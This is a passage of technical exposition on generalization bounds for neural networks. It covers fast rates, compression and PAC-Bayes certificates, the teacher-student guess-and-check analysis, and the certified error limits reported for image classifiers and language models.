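With a suitable loss function, the required sample can grow at the slower rate even when labels are noisy. Suppose the predictions and labels lie between −1 and 1, the loss is squared error, and the class contains h*, the function that gives the average label for each input. For any other h in the class, the excess loss L(h) − L(h*) equals the average of (h − h*)². The difference between the two losses on one example is (h − h*)(h + h* − 2y), and the second factor is at most 4 in absolute value, so the variance of the difference is at most 16 times the excess loss. This variance is small when h is nearly as good as h*, so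 comparing the two takes fewer examples.

With this variance and a range of 8 for the difference, Bernstein's inequality implies that a predictor with excess loss ε has sample loss no higher than that of h* with probability at most exp(−nε/37.4). For 1,000 candidates, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 37,000 examples are enough, whereas Hoeffding's inequality applied to the same differences gives 3.2 million. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher Complexities*, call this link between variance and excess loss the key property behind fast rates. For squared loss, the link also holds if the class is bounded and convex. A convex class contains every weighted average of any two members, which is not usually true of the networks of a fixed architecture.

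### The optimal bound between the two rates

Most classifiers are neither perfect nor near chance. Let L* be the lowest population loss in the class. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, published a learning method in August 2026 whose classifier ĥ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(ĥ) ≤ L* + C ( √( L*(d + ln(1/δ)) / n ) + (d + ln(1/δ)) / n )

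for a constant C. Solving for n gives a cost of order (d + ln(1/δ)) · (L*/ε² + 1/ε). This has the same shape as Bernstein's sample size, with L* where the variance was. If the best network has an error rate of 3%, the cost grows like 1/ε while ε is well above 0.03 and like 1/ε² when it is well below.

Lower bounds that go back to Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi imply that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The previous best result had an extra factor of ln⁵(n/d) on the 1/n term, which is about 16,000 when there are 1,000 examples per unit of VC dimension. Existing proofs for choosing the network with the fewest training errors also fall short of the optimum by logarithmic factors.

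The method works in three steps, and its output may lie outside the class.

1. A leave-one-out rule predicts the label of one example from all the other examples. Its error rate over the sample exceeds the best in the class by at most 120√(d·L*/n) + 7202·d/n, where L* here is the lowest error rate on the sample itself.
2. The method applies this rule to the first k examples, then to the first k + 1, and so on up to 2k − 1, and averages the k resulting predictors. Here k is about a third of the sample.
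3. The remaining third decides the threshold at which the averaged score becomes a "yes".

The main theorem has C = 2·10⁸ and ln(48/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). Even in the easiest case, with d = 1, L* = 0 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the error rate is 2·10⁸ · (1 + ln 960)/n, which stays above 100% until n reaches about 1.6 billion. For the version in the abstract, which has ln(1/δ) and a constant of 7·10⁸, that threshold is 2.8 billion.

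For the brightness thresholds for cat photographs, which have d = 1, a direct argument gives a much smaller sample size. If some threshold is perfect, a threshold with no errors on the sample can have an error rate above ε only if the sample contains no photographs from a region of probability ε just above the perfect threshold, or none from such a region just below it. This has probability at most 2(1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 36 photographs are enough, compared with about 16 billion from the general theorem.

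Much of the constant comes from the last step. Before that step, Mathiasen and colleagues have a randomised predictor with a constant of 17,000, which gives a limit below 100% once there are about 173,000 examples in the same case. They wanted the exponent and the dependence on d, δ and L*, and did not try to keep the constant small. Their result establishes how the required sample grows, but anyone who needs an actual number of examples has to get it elsewhere.

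### Real-valued outputs

The VC dimension applies to yes-or-no predictors. For real-valued predictors, theorists use the fat-shattering dimension at a scale γ, which ignores variation smaller than γ. It is the largest number of inputs that can each be given a fixed threshold such that, for every way of labeling the inputs "high" or "low", some function in the class is at least γ/2 above the threshold at each high input and at least γ/2 below it at each low one.

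In October 2026, Alon, Hanneke and colleagues proved in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* that if a class with values between −1 and 1 has this dimension equal to d, on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples bring every empirical average within γ + ε of its expected value. Earlier results had either extra logarithmic factors or an error of several times γ.

More data cannot remove the γ. Suppose we add to each function a term of size γ/2 that depends on a separate input and can vary arbitrarily with it. This term acts like the lookup program with a small amplitude. It can be close to its lowest value at every sampled point and close to its highest everywhere else, so the empirical average is too low by nearly γ at any sample size.

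A total error of ε therefore requires a γ below ε, and d may grow as γ shrinks. For linear functions with weights and inputs of length at most 1, the dimension is of order 1/γ², so using a single scale gives a sample size of order 1/ε⁴. The class actually needs only order 1/ε² samples, because its Rademacher complexity is at most 1/√n. Alon and colleagues note that their theorem's bound may be improved for a particular class when more is known about its behaviour at finer scales. Their constants are unspecified, so this bound also gives no numerical sample sizes.

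### Smooth target functions

The bounds so far assume a fixed class and give the number of samples needed to choose well within it. If we know only that the target function is smooth, the class has to grow with the data, and the required sample size can grow as a very large power of the inverse tolerance.

Call a function of D inputs β-smooth if, near any point, a polynomial approximates it with an error of order (distance)^β. Cut the input cube into cells of side s and fit a polynomial to the noisy labels in each. The squared approximation error is of order s^(2β). The noise adds an error of order one over the number of examples per cell, which is 1/(n·s^D). Setting both to ε gives s = ε^(1/(2β)) and

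n ≈ ε^(−(2β + D)/(2β)).

Charles Stone proved in 1982 that no method has a smaller exponent over all such targets. For β = 2, the exponent is 1.25 with one input, 3.5 with ten and 26 with a hundred. At an exponent of 26, halving the squared error multiplies the required sample by 67 million. These exponents apply when ε is a squared error. If ε is instead the typical size of the error itself, they double, reaching 52 with a hundred inputs.

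This sample size is for the worst smooth function, so it doesn't predict how much data neural networks need in practice. Targets with more structure need fewer samples. Suppose the target combines its 100 inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, with a 2-smooth function of two inputs at every step. Johannes Schmidt-Hieber proved that suitably sized and sparse ReLU networks that come close to minimising the empirical squared loss achieve the rate for the hardest single step, up to logarithmic factors. With two inputs per step the exponent is 6/4 = 1.5, and the full 100 inputs affect only the constants. His result doesn't establish that ordinary training finds such a network or that real targets have this form. Compositional structure in real data is a plausible explanation of why deep networks can learn from the amount of data they have, but it remains a hypothesis.

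### Gaps and learning curves

A learning curve plots the trained network's population loss, estimated on a test set, against the number of training examples. Its slope is easy to confuse with the exponent of a bound on the generalization gap.

Suppose a language model's test loss falls like n^(−0.1). Doubling the data lowers the loss by 7%, and halving the loss takes 1,024 times the data. The exponent of 10 in this data requirement describes the loss itself, while the exponent of 2 in Hoeffding's bound describes the gap between empirical and population loss. If the model sees each document only once, its loss on the next batch, measured before the update, is an average over fresh examples, so the model counts as fixed for that batch. Hoeffding's inequality then applies, and the gap is small throughout training. The loss falls slowly because the model is still learning about the target. For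 a classifier with no errors on its training set, however, the gap equals the population loss, so both fall at the same rate as n grows.

Excess loss can also fall much faster than a worst-case bound. Suppose two fixed networks have error rates that differ by Δ, and training picks the one with fewer errors on n examples. By Hoeffding's inequality for the difference of the two losses, the chance of picking the wrong network is at most exp(−nΔ²/2), so the expected excess loss is at most Δ·exp(−nΔ²/2). For 10,000 examples and Δ = 0.05, this is about 0.0000002. The largest value over all Δ is 0.006, at Δ = 0.01. A bound that covers every distribution must use this largest value, which shrinks like 1/√n because the Δ that gives it shrinks as the sample grows. On any one distribution, Δ is fixed and the excess loss falls exponentially with n.

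Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, determined how fast the best achievable excess loss can fall when the constants may depend on the distribution. It falls exponentially for every finite class with at least two members. For an infinite class it falls almost exponentially, faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slowly, depending on the structure of the class. Networks of a given architecture with 32-bit weights form a finite class, so in principle their excess loss can eventually fall exponentially. But with millions of weights, many networks have nearly the same error rate as the best one, and the exponential drop may begin only at sample sizes too large to collect in practice.

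## Charging a trained network for the bits needed to describe it

The union bound over a finite class gives every network the same share of the failure probability, δ/|H|. The shares can also be unequal, as long as they are set before seeing the data. A larger share gives a network a tighter bound on the gap between its empirical and population loss, so the bound can be useful for some networks even when the class is enormous.

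### Unequal shares of the failure probability

Give each network h a prior weight P(h), with weights that add up to at most 1, and allow it a failure probability of P(h)δ. The one-sided Hoeffding inequality for that network alone then gives a tolerance t(h) that solves

exp(−2n·t(h)²/B²) = P(h)δ.

By the union bound, the chance that any network's population loss exceeds its empirical loss by its own tolerance or more is at most the sum of all the P(h)δ, which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every network satisfies

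L(h) ≤ L_n(h) + B √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

This bound holds for all networks simultaneously, so it holds for the trained network no matter how training used the sample. Giving every network the same weight, 1/|H|, recovers the earlier bound.

Suppose someone has 10,000 photographs and 1,000 candidate networks, and expects a particular network to do best. With equal weights and δ = 0.05, each candidate has a tolerance of 0.0223. If the favourite gets a weight of one half and the other 999 share the rest equally, the favourite's tolerance falls to 0.0136 and the others' rises only to 0.0230. The bound holds for any weights fixed in advance, whether or not they reflect anyone's beliefs, and a poor guess only makes it looser.

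### From weights to code lengths

Writing down a prior weight for each of the 2^(32p) networks with p stored parameters is impossible, but a code assigns the prior weights automatically. In a prefix-free code, every network has its own string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. If the results of repeated fair coin tosses are recorded as bits, the record begins with a given ℓ-bit string with probability 2^(−ℓ). It can begin with at most one network's string, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. This fact, called Kraft's inequality, allows a network with an ℓ-bit string to have a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ). Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that, conversely, any prior P yields a code in which network h has a string of about log₂(1/P(h)) bits.

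An ordinary compressed file is not prefix-free, because nothing in it marks where it ends. The repair is to pay for the length as well. Give each file of C bits the weight 2^(−C)/C². The 2^C files of that length then weigh 1/C² together, and the sum over all lengths from two bits upwards is about 0.64. For a network with a file of C bits, this gives

ln(1/P(h)) ≤ C ln 2 + 2 ln C,

the formula that Lotfi and colleagues use for language models. They start from a prior that weights a network by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Nobody can compute that length, but any actual file puts an upper limit on it.

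The table shows how the length of a network's description affects the bound with 60,000 training examples, B = 1 and δ = 0.05. The last column applies to a network with no training errors. It uses the exact probability (1 − p)ⁿ that a network with error rate p makes no errors, instead of Hoeffding's inequality.

| File size in bits | Added to the empirical loss | Limit on the error rate if there are no training errors |
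|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 points | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 7.7 points | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 24.1 points | 10.9% |
| 100,000 | 76.0 points | 68.5% |

At a tolerance of 0.1, the file can have about 1,700 bits. The same limit allowed only 53 weights of 32 bits each, but the network can now have millions of weights if its file is short enough. At a tolerance of 0.01, each additional bit requires about 3,500 more examples.

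*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) records the file's length with the Elias δ code, which reduces the total charge for a 1,000-bit file from 1,020 bits to 1,016.

No code can give a useful limit for a network that fits random labels. Suppose the network reproduces 50,000 random labels in ten classes. Anyone with the photographs and the network's file can recover the labels, so the file cannot on average be shorter than the labels, which take log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits each. Putting C = 3.32n into the formula for a network without training errors gives a limit of 1 − exp(−ln 10), or 90%, which is exactly the population loss of such a network. The length term raises the limit slightly.

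### Making the file short

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, describe a practical way to get a short file. In outline:

1. Fix in advance everything that someone would need to turn the file back into a network: the architecture, its D random starting weights θ₀, a random matrix M with D rows and d columns, the file format and a list of settings to try.
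2. Train in a small subspace. The network's weights are θ = θ₀ + Mw, and training adjusts only the d numbers in w. D can be in the millions while d is in the thousands.
3. Quantize w by rounding each of its numbers to the nearest of a few levels. Continue training for a while, so that the levels and the rounded numbers adjust to each other.
4. Encode the result. Arithmetic coding, which spends fewer bits on frequent levels, needs at most d·H bits plus about 3, where H is the entropy of the level frequencies in bits. The file also has to contain the levels, at 16 bits each, and their frequencies, at ⌈log₂ d⌉ bits each.
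5. Measure the empirical loss of the quantized network and add the tolerance for its file.
6. Repeat with other settings, keep the lowest bound and add the bits that record the winning setting.

With d = 1,000, seven levels and an entropy of 2 bits, the file is about 2,184 bits long, which adds 11.3 points to the empirical loss with 60,000 examples. Increasing d helps the network fit the data but lengthens the file, so the best d lies between the extremes and is larger for harder tasks.

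For language models, Lotfi and colleagues try 576 combinations of settings, including six subspace sizes and eight amounts of smoothing. Recording which combination was chosen takes 10 bits, which would raise the 11.3 points by only 0.03.

Measuring the empirical loss can take a lot of compute when the training set has millions of documents. Lotfi and colleagues therefore run the language model on 10,000 documents drawn at random from the training set. The model does not depend on which documents are drawn, so Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed network limits the error this sampling adds. The bound gains a second square-root term, with 10,000 in place of n.

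The guarantee covers the compressed network. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), an earlier work that also derives a bound from code length, likewise states its guarantee for the compressed model. Bazinet and colleagues use the compressed network h to extend such a guarantee to the original network f. For the zero–one loss, f can only err where h errs or where the two disagree. Disagreements can be counted without labels, so fresh unlabelled photographs are enough. Suppose h has a certified error rate of at most 12%, and the two networks disagree on 200 of 10,000 new photographs. The one-sided inequality limits their disagreement rate to 3.2%, so f errs at most 15.2% of the time, with a failure probability of at most 2δ. If those 10,000 photographs can be labelled, it is better to use them as a test set instead.

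If the starting point is a pretrained model, the file only has to describe the change to it. Lamb and colleagues adapt Llama Guard 3, a safety model with eight billion weights, by training as little as one number for each of its 32 layers. At 2 bits each, these numbers take 64 bits. Each layer also needs a 16-bit scale to convert the rounded numbers back, which adds 512 bits. Sharing one scale across all layers reduces the total from 576 bits to 80. With 60,000 examples, this would reduce the tolerance from 5.9 points to 2.4.

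Yang and colleagues estimate a network's description length from the training run instead of from a file. They train a network on the first block of examples, use it to encode the labels of the next block, train on both blocks, and so on. The regret is the total number of bits spent on the labels minus the number that the final network would need for them. They prove that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is at least the description length of the trained weights under the distribution that the training method induces. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the correlation between the regret and the generalization gap was above 0.9. Since the inequality holds for the expected regret, the regret of a single run is better suited to comparing networks than to certifying one.

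### PAC-Bayes: paying for a region instead of a point

A code has to identify one particular network, even if many others nearby are just as good. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid paying for that unnecessary precision. They apply to a distribution Q over networks, which the user may choose after seeing the data, and compare it with a prior distribution P fixed in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

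E_Q[L(h)] ≤ E_Q[L_n(h)] + B √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ),

where E_Q is the average over networks drawn from Q, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over the same draws. If Q puts all its weight on one network, KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/P(h)), and the bound is the weighted union bound with a slightly larger logarithm.

The proof replaces the union bound with an average over the prior. Let f(h) = 2n(L(h) − L_n(h))²/B².

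1. For each fixed h, the expected value of exp(f(h)) over the draw of the sample is at most 2√n. This is a sharpened relative of Hoeffding's inequality, due to Andreas Maurer.
2. P does not depend on the sample, so the average of exp(f(h)) over P also has an expected value of at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, it is at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. For any Q, the average of f under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under P. This is the change-of-measure inequality, and it holds for all Q simultaneously.
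4. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares. Solving for the average gap gives the bound.

To see how the KL term can lower the tolerance, take a network with 1,000 weights of 8 bits each and a prior that treats all 2^8,000 settings equally. Specifying one setting takes 8,000 bits, which gives a tolerance of 21.5 percentage points with 60,000 examples. Suppose the last five bits of every weight make no difference to the loss. Then 2^5,000 settings are equally good, and a Q that is uniform over them has a KL divergence of only 3,000 bits from the prior. The tolerance falls to 13.2 points. Lotfi and colleagues explain this reduction in their 2022 paper as getting bits back, since a sender who doesn't mind which good network the receiver gets can use the free choice to transmit another message.

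For real-valued weights, P and Q are usually normal distributions. If a weight has mean w₀ and variance λ under P, and mean w and variance s under Q, its contribution to the KL term is

½ ( s/λ − 1 + (w − w₀)²/λ + ln(λ/s) ).

A weight that keeps its prior mean and variance adds nothing to the description length. A weight whose standard deviation must be 10 times smaller than the prior's adds at least 1.8 nats, or 2.6 bits, and one whose standard deviation must be 1,000 times smaller adds at least 6.4 nats. A wide, flat region of good weights therefore takes few bits to describe, because Q can have a large variance without raising the empirical loss.

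The bound is useful for a large network only if the loss is very flat around the trained weights. With a million weights and 60,000 examples, the square-root term stays below 1 only if the average description length per weight is less than about 0.12 nats. Even if no weight moved from its prior mean, the training loss would have to stay low under noise in every weight with a standard deviation about two thirds of the prior's.

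Dziugaite and Roy look for such a region by starting from a trained network and adjusting the means and variances of Q to minimise the bound itself. They hypothesise that gradient training succeeds when it finds a solution surrounded by a large volume of nearly equally good ones. They choose the prior variance λ from an infinite grid, giving the j-th value a share of the failure probability proportional to 1/j². Choosing the hundredth value then adds only about 10 nats to the numerator.

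The guarantee is for a random network, which draws new weights from Q for every prediction. It bounds the average population loss over Q, but not the loss of the network at Q's centre, which people usually deploy. For yes-or-no answers, a majority vote over Q errs at most twice as often as the random network, because at least half of Q's probability must be on wrong networks whenever the vote is wrong. Lamb and colleagues avoid the problem by putting all of Q's probability on a single network, but they lose the bits that a flat region would save.

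The prior may also depend on data that are not used to compute L_n. A user can train a network on 50,000 photographs, centre the prior on it and compute the bound on another 10,000. But if Q stays at the prior, the KL term is zero and the result is essentially a test-set bound. Lotfi and colleagues found in 2022 that this is nearly what happens in practice. Such a bound is valid, but it does not explain why training on the first 50,000 photographs produced a good network.

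### Describing a network by its training examples

Some learning methods produce a predictor that depends on only a few of the training examples. A support vector machine, for example, depends only on its support vectors, the examples nearest to the boundary between classes or on the wrong side of it. Sample compression describes such a predictor by listing the examples it depends on.

If m positions in the sample are chosen in advance, the predictor that the method builds from the examples at those positions is independent of the other n − m examples, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to its average loss on them. The weighted union bound then covers every possible choice of positions. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) divides the failure probability among the subset sizes, then equally among the subsets of each size, because nobody knows in advance which subset will work. With a share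 proportional to 1/(m + 1)² for size m, a predictor built from 100 of 60,000 examples has a tolerance of 7.9 points. Specifying the 100 examples takes about 10.6 bits each, so the penalty is roughly the same as for a 1,060-bit file.

Ordinary training uses every example, so it doesn't identify a small subset that determines the network. The Pick-To-Learn method makes a network compressible by training it on a small set, adding the examples on which it does worst, and repeating until it does well on the rest. The whole procedure, including the random seed, must be reproducible because the subset has to determine the final network.

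### When a small network computes the target function

A trained network may have a short description because the target function is simple, even if nobody has written that description down. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case for yes-or-no labels. It assumes that a small network, the teacher, labels every input correctly. The student is a wider network of the same depth, and every weight in both networks has one of Q possible values, including zero. The paper replaces gradient training with guess and check, which draws all the student's weights at random, with every value equally likely, and repeats until a student fits all the training examples.

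Let p̃ be the probability that one random student computes the same function as the teacher. Their result is that

n ≥ ( ln(1/p̃) + 3 ln(2/δ) ) / ε

examples are enough for the chosen student to have a population loss below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, if p̃ is below one half and δ below one fifth. The argument has four steps.

1. Imagine drawing the whole list of random students before the sample. The list is then fixed relative to the data.
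2. The chance that none of the first τ students matches the teacher is (1 − p̃)^τ. This is small once τ is a few times 1/p̃.
3. A student that matches the teacher fits every possible sample, so guess and check stops no later than the first match. The chosen student is therefore among the first τ.
4. Those τ students form a finite class that contains a perfect predictor, and for such a class (ln τ + ln(1/δ))/ε examples suffice. Since τ is about 1/p̃, the sample size is about ln(1/p̃)/ε.

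PAC-Bayes leads to the same quantity. The students that fit the sample form a distribution whose KL divergence from the prior is ln(1/q), where q is the probability that a random student fits. Every match fits, so q is at least p̃ and the divergence is at most ln(1/p̃). (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.)

The probability p̃ is surprisingly large because many settings of the student's weights compute the same function. For example, a student might have 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 1,000 units and no biases, while its teacher has 10 hidden units. To match the teacher, ten of the student's hidden units need the right incoming and outgoing weights, and the other 990 need outgoing weights of zero. That fixes 8,840 weights, but the about 776,000 incoming weights of those 990 units can take any values.

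With 2-bit weights (Q = 4), ln(1/p̃) is at most 12,255, and guaranteeing an error rate below 1% takes about 1.23 million examples. A student as small as the teacher would need 1.09 million. If all 785,000 of the large student's weights were counted, it would need 109 million. With 60,000 examples, the theorem guarantees an error rate below 20.4%.

In some architectures, a match fixes many more weights than the teacher has. In a deeper network, silencing a unit means zeroing its connections to every unit that matters in the next layer. If two adjacent layers each have 100 units in the teacher and 1,000 in the student, then, leaving out biases, the teacher has 10,000 weights between them and the student has a million. A match fixes 100,000, the geometric mean of the two. If each unit also has its own scaling factor, setting that factor to zero silences the unit, and a match fixes only 11,000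 values. Standard techniques such as batch normalization include such factors.

The other assumptions are demanding. The labels must contain no errors, and if the teacher is only approximately right, the required sample size grows like 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Buzaglo and colleagues' result for continuous weights covers only two-layer networks and requires the data to lie a minimum distance from the teacher's boundaries.

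Nobody knows whether real tasks have small teachers. By the paper's approximate calculation, if ImageNet had a teacher with about 241,000 weights, the bound would match the error rate of about 30% that ResNet18, a standard network, has on that dataset. The paper cannot check whether such a teacher exists, and its theorem covers a single yes-or-no output, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The result explains how a large network could learn from few examples, but it doesn't certify any particular network, because computing the bound requires the size of the unknown teacher.

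Guess and check is also very different from gradient training, and nobody could run it at this scale. In the example above, the guaranteed chance of a match is about one in 10^5,322 per draw. The theorem shows that bad networks are rare among those that fit. With 60,000 examples and ε = 0.3, all but a fraction of 10^(−415) of the fitting students have an error rate below 30%, for nearly every sample. Gradient training would need a strong bias toward the bad networks to produce one. But it doesn't pick networks at random, and the theorem can't rule out such a bias.

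Researchers disagree about whether randomly drawn networks that fit the training data generalize as well as networks trained by gradient descent. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) summarises two sets of experiments. Chiang and colleagues found that the two methods did equally well. Peleg and Hein attributed that result to confounding factors and found that drawing networks at random until one fits, known as guess and check, did worse, especially for wide networks.

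Alexander and colleagues then proved a case in which guess and check does worse than gradient descent. The task is to reconstruct a matrix from a few measurements by writing it as a product of weight matrices. As the width grows with the number of measurements fixed, a random solution that fits the measurements becomes no better than one drawn without looking at the data. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent succeeds in a linear two-layer version of the task. Greater depth instead helps guess and check, which approaches a perfect reconstruction in deep linear networks when the target is simple enough. These findings are compatible with the teacher result, because the sample size it requires also grows with the student's width and exceeds any fixed sample once the student is wide enough. Applying the teacher result to a gradient-trained network requires a separate argument that gradient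 descent behaves like a random draw in that case.

### How people get these bounds wrong

The worst mistake is choosing the prior or the code after seeing the data. Someone could build the lookup program that stores all its training photographs, then design a file format in which the two bits "01" stand for that program. The formula would add only 0.7 points to the program's empirical loss of zero, but its population loss would still be 50%. The same error is harder to notice when a pretrained model replaces the file format. Lamb and colleagues require that everything used to rebuild the network, including the pretrained model, be independent of the certification sample. A language model that saw a public benchmark during pretraining fails this condition on that benchmark, even if the later adaptation takes only 80 bits.

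A common mistake is to leave choices out of the bit count. Someone who tries 1,000 random starting points and reports the best result has to add 10 bits, because rebuilding the network requires knowing which starting point was used. For the same reason, the file must include learned quantization levels, per-layer scales and the size of the subspace. It can omit the learning rate and the moment when training stopped if it reproduces the network without them. A reader can check a claimed bound by asking whether someone with only the file and the materials fixed in advance could rebuild exactly the network whose empirical loss appears in the bound.

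## What the best certificates for deep networks achieve

Since 2017, researchers have computed upper bounds on the population loss of real deep networks that hold even when computed from the networks' own training data. A certificate is such a bound together with its failure probability. The best certificates now come within a few percentage points of the measured error. Most of that progress came from certifying a much simpler network than the one people use, or from starting with a model that already performs well.

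A certified bound is hard to interpret without knowing which network it covers and whether everything fixed in advance, such as a pretrained model, was independent of the sample. A bound computed from a held-out test set is the natural comparison because it applies directly to the deployed network.

### Image classifiers

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first certificates better than guessing for networks with many more weights than training examples. They trained fully connected networks of 326,000 to 2.4 million weights on 55,000 MNIST images to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The certified error rates were between 16% and 22%, compared with about 3% on held-out images and 50% for guessing. For the network with 471,600 weights, the KL divergence from the prior was about 5,100 nats, or 0.01 per weight, so most weights could vary almost as widely as under the prior without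 harming accuracy. With random labels, the same procedure gave an error bound above 100%.

The prior was centred on the random starting weights, so nothing fixed in advance depended on the images. But the certificate covers the randomized network, not the ordinary trained one. Simply testing the randomized network on 55,000 fresh images would have bounded its error rate below 4%.

ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, is much harder. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Wenda Zhou and colleagues compressed a MobileNet, a network small enough for phones, and certified an error rate of at most 96.5%. Random guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time, so the certificate guarantees that the compressed network is right at least 35 times as often. An uncompressed MobileNet is wrong on about 30% of new photographs, and a test on 50,000 of them measures that rate to within about half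 a percentage point.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues' 2022 compression method lowered the limit on ImageNet error to 93.5%. For compressed networks, it also gave limits of 11.6% on ten-class MNIST and 58.2% on CIFAR-10. When they trained the starting network on part of the data and certified on the rest, the limits fell to 16.6% on CIFAR-10 and 40.9% on ImageNet. These lower limits are close to test-set bounds.

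### Language models trained from scratch

Lotfi and colleagues computed the first non-vacuous certificates for language model pretraining. They trained GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with more than nine billion tokens. To keep the file short, they trained with LoRA in a small random subspace. LoRA makes each update to a large weight matrix a product of two thin matrices.

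The compressed model's certified loss is 12.12 bits per token, against 15.62 for guessing uniformly among all 50,257 tokens. A loss of b bits is equivalent to guessing uniformly among 2^b tokens, so the certified loss corresponds to about 4,450 tokens. On validation text, the compressed model had a loss of 10.53 bits, equivalent to about 1,480 tokens. The ordinary GPT-2 Small reached 4.35 bits, or about 20 tokens, but its certified loss was 70.76 bits. The certified upper limit on the compressed model's error rate for the next token was 96.41%, and the limit on how often the correct token was missing from its 100 most likely choices was 58.34%.

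The certificate requires no assumption about a pretrained model, because training started from random weights. Its weakness is that it covers a compressed model nobody would deploy. Lotfi and colleagues report that this model often writes ungrammatical text.

A test set of 10,000 held-out documents would instead have certified the useful model, the ordinary GPT-2 Small, at about 4.6 bits after smoothing. With a smoothing share of α = 0.01, the one-sided Hoeffding tolerance is 0.27 bits, and smoothing adds at most 0.015 bits.

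Lotfi and colleagues also certified four larger models, with up to 849 million weights, on the same data. The limits ranged from 11.95 to 12.10 bits, all lower than for the 124-million-weight model, but by at most 0.17 bits. They conclude that larger models generalize better, but the evidence is thin because the differences are so small and the limits on the error rate for the 100 most likely tokens were slightly worse for every larger model. They did, however, tune the larger models much less. The safer conclusion is that multiplying the number of weights by seven hardly changed the certificate, whereas a bound that counts weights would have grown considerably.

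To test whether the certificate depends on structure in the data, a further experiment shuffled the tokens within each training sequence. The bound on the next-token error rate became vacuous, while the bounds on the loss in bits and on the error rate for the 100 most likely tokens got worse but still beat guessing. Bounds based on the architecture alone cannot show this difference.

### Certifying the unmodified network

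All these certificates cover a stand-in. The disagreement bound of Bazinet and colleagues carries a certificate over from a simple network h, the surrogate, to the network f that people want to use. For the zero–one loss, it adds a limit on how often the two disagree:

L(f) ≤ L(h) + P( f(x) ≠ h(x) ).

Any method that works for a simple network can bound the first term, and the exact binomial bound, computed from disagreements on fresh unlabelled inputs, covers the second. Neither bound involves the complexity of f, so f can have any architecture and may train on all the labelled data used for the surrogate's certificate, but it must not train on the unlabelled inputs. In an MNIST experiment, the certificate varied a lot between runs with fewer than 1,000 unlabelled images and improved little beyond that.

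Bazinet and colleagues certified a convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. After setting aside a validation set, they had 43,200 labelled and 10,800 unlabelled images for MNIST, and 36,000 and 9,000 for CIFAR-10. The certified error rates, at 99% confidence, depended heavily on the surrogate:

- With a surrogate trained on a random part of the labelled data and tested on the rest, the limits were 1.79% on MNIST and 17.36% on CIFAR-10.
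- With a compressed surrogate, they were 3.45% and 35.06%.
- With a random surrogate and a PAC-Bayes bound, they were 4.83% and 28.13%.
- With Pick-To-Learn, which builds the surrogate from a small set of training examples, they were 3.90% and 57.13%.

The target networks had measured error rates of 0.50% and 5.84%. An older type of bound, based on the size of the weights, gave a limit of about 4 · 10²¹% for the CIFAR-10 network.

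The best certificates in this list are test-set bounds for the surrogate plus a penalty for disagreement. Even the compressed and PAC-Bayes surrogates depended mostly on held-out data. They were pretrained on 20% of the MNIST images and at least half of the CIFAR-10 images before certification. On CIFAR-10, the PAC-Bayes surrogate's KL divergence was 1.62 nats, so training on the remaining images barely moved it from its starting point. Bazinet and colleagues report that the compressed surrogate improved marginally, if at all, after pretraining.

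The two-step sum can never be below 2L(h) − L(f), even with unlimited data, because two classifiers disagree at least as often as their error rates differ. The compressed surrogate for CIFAR-10 had a test error of 14.95%, so the sum could not be lower than about 24%. The surrogate itself had a certificate of 20.15%, while the far better target network had one of 35.06%, so choosing between them by certificate would select the worse network.

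If the unlabelled images had labels, a direct test would give a much tighter bound. For a network with 54 errors on 10,800 images, the exact 99% upper limit on the error rate is 0.68%, compared with 1.79% from disagreement. For 526 errors on 9,000 images, it is 6.4%, compared with 17.36%. The disagreement method therefore makes sense only when labels are hard to get and inputs are plentiful. It doesn't help even then for cross-entropy, because its useful form needs labels on the held-out images, and those labels could be used to test f directly.

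Bazinet and colleagues also certified two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Each surrogate was a pretrained model with an update of about 2 kilobytes, learned partly from the target's answers on unlabelled reviews. Because the surrogate trained on those reviews, the length of its file loosens both parts of the sum. The measured Huber losses were 0.012 for DistilBERT and 0.010 for GPT-2, far below the certified limits of 0.059 and 0.152. The limits on the error rate were below 50%, the rate for random guessing, for both targets, and were 14.4% and 25.1% for the surrogates alone. GPT-2 was pretrained on web text, which could in principle include some of the reviews.

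The same count of disagreements can compare two networks when neither has a useful certificate. For both language models, Bazinet and colleagues found a version with weights rounded to 4 bits whose error rate is within about 2 percentage points of the original's. This guarantee is useful for replacing a model with a smaller copy.

### Counting features instead of weights

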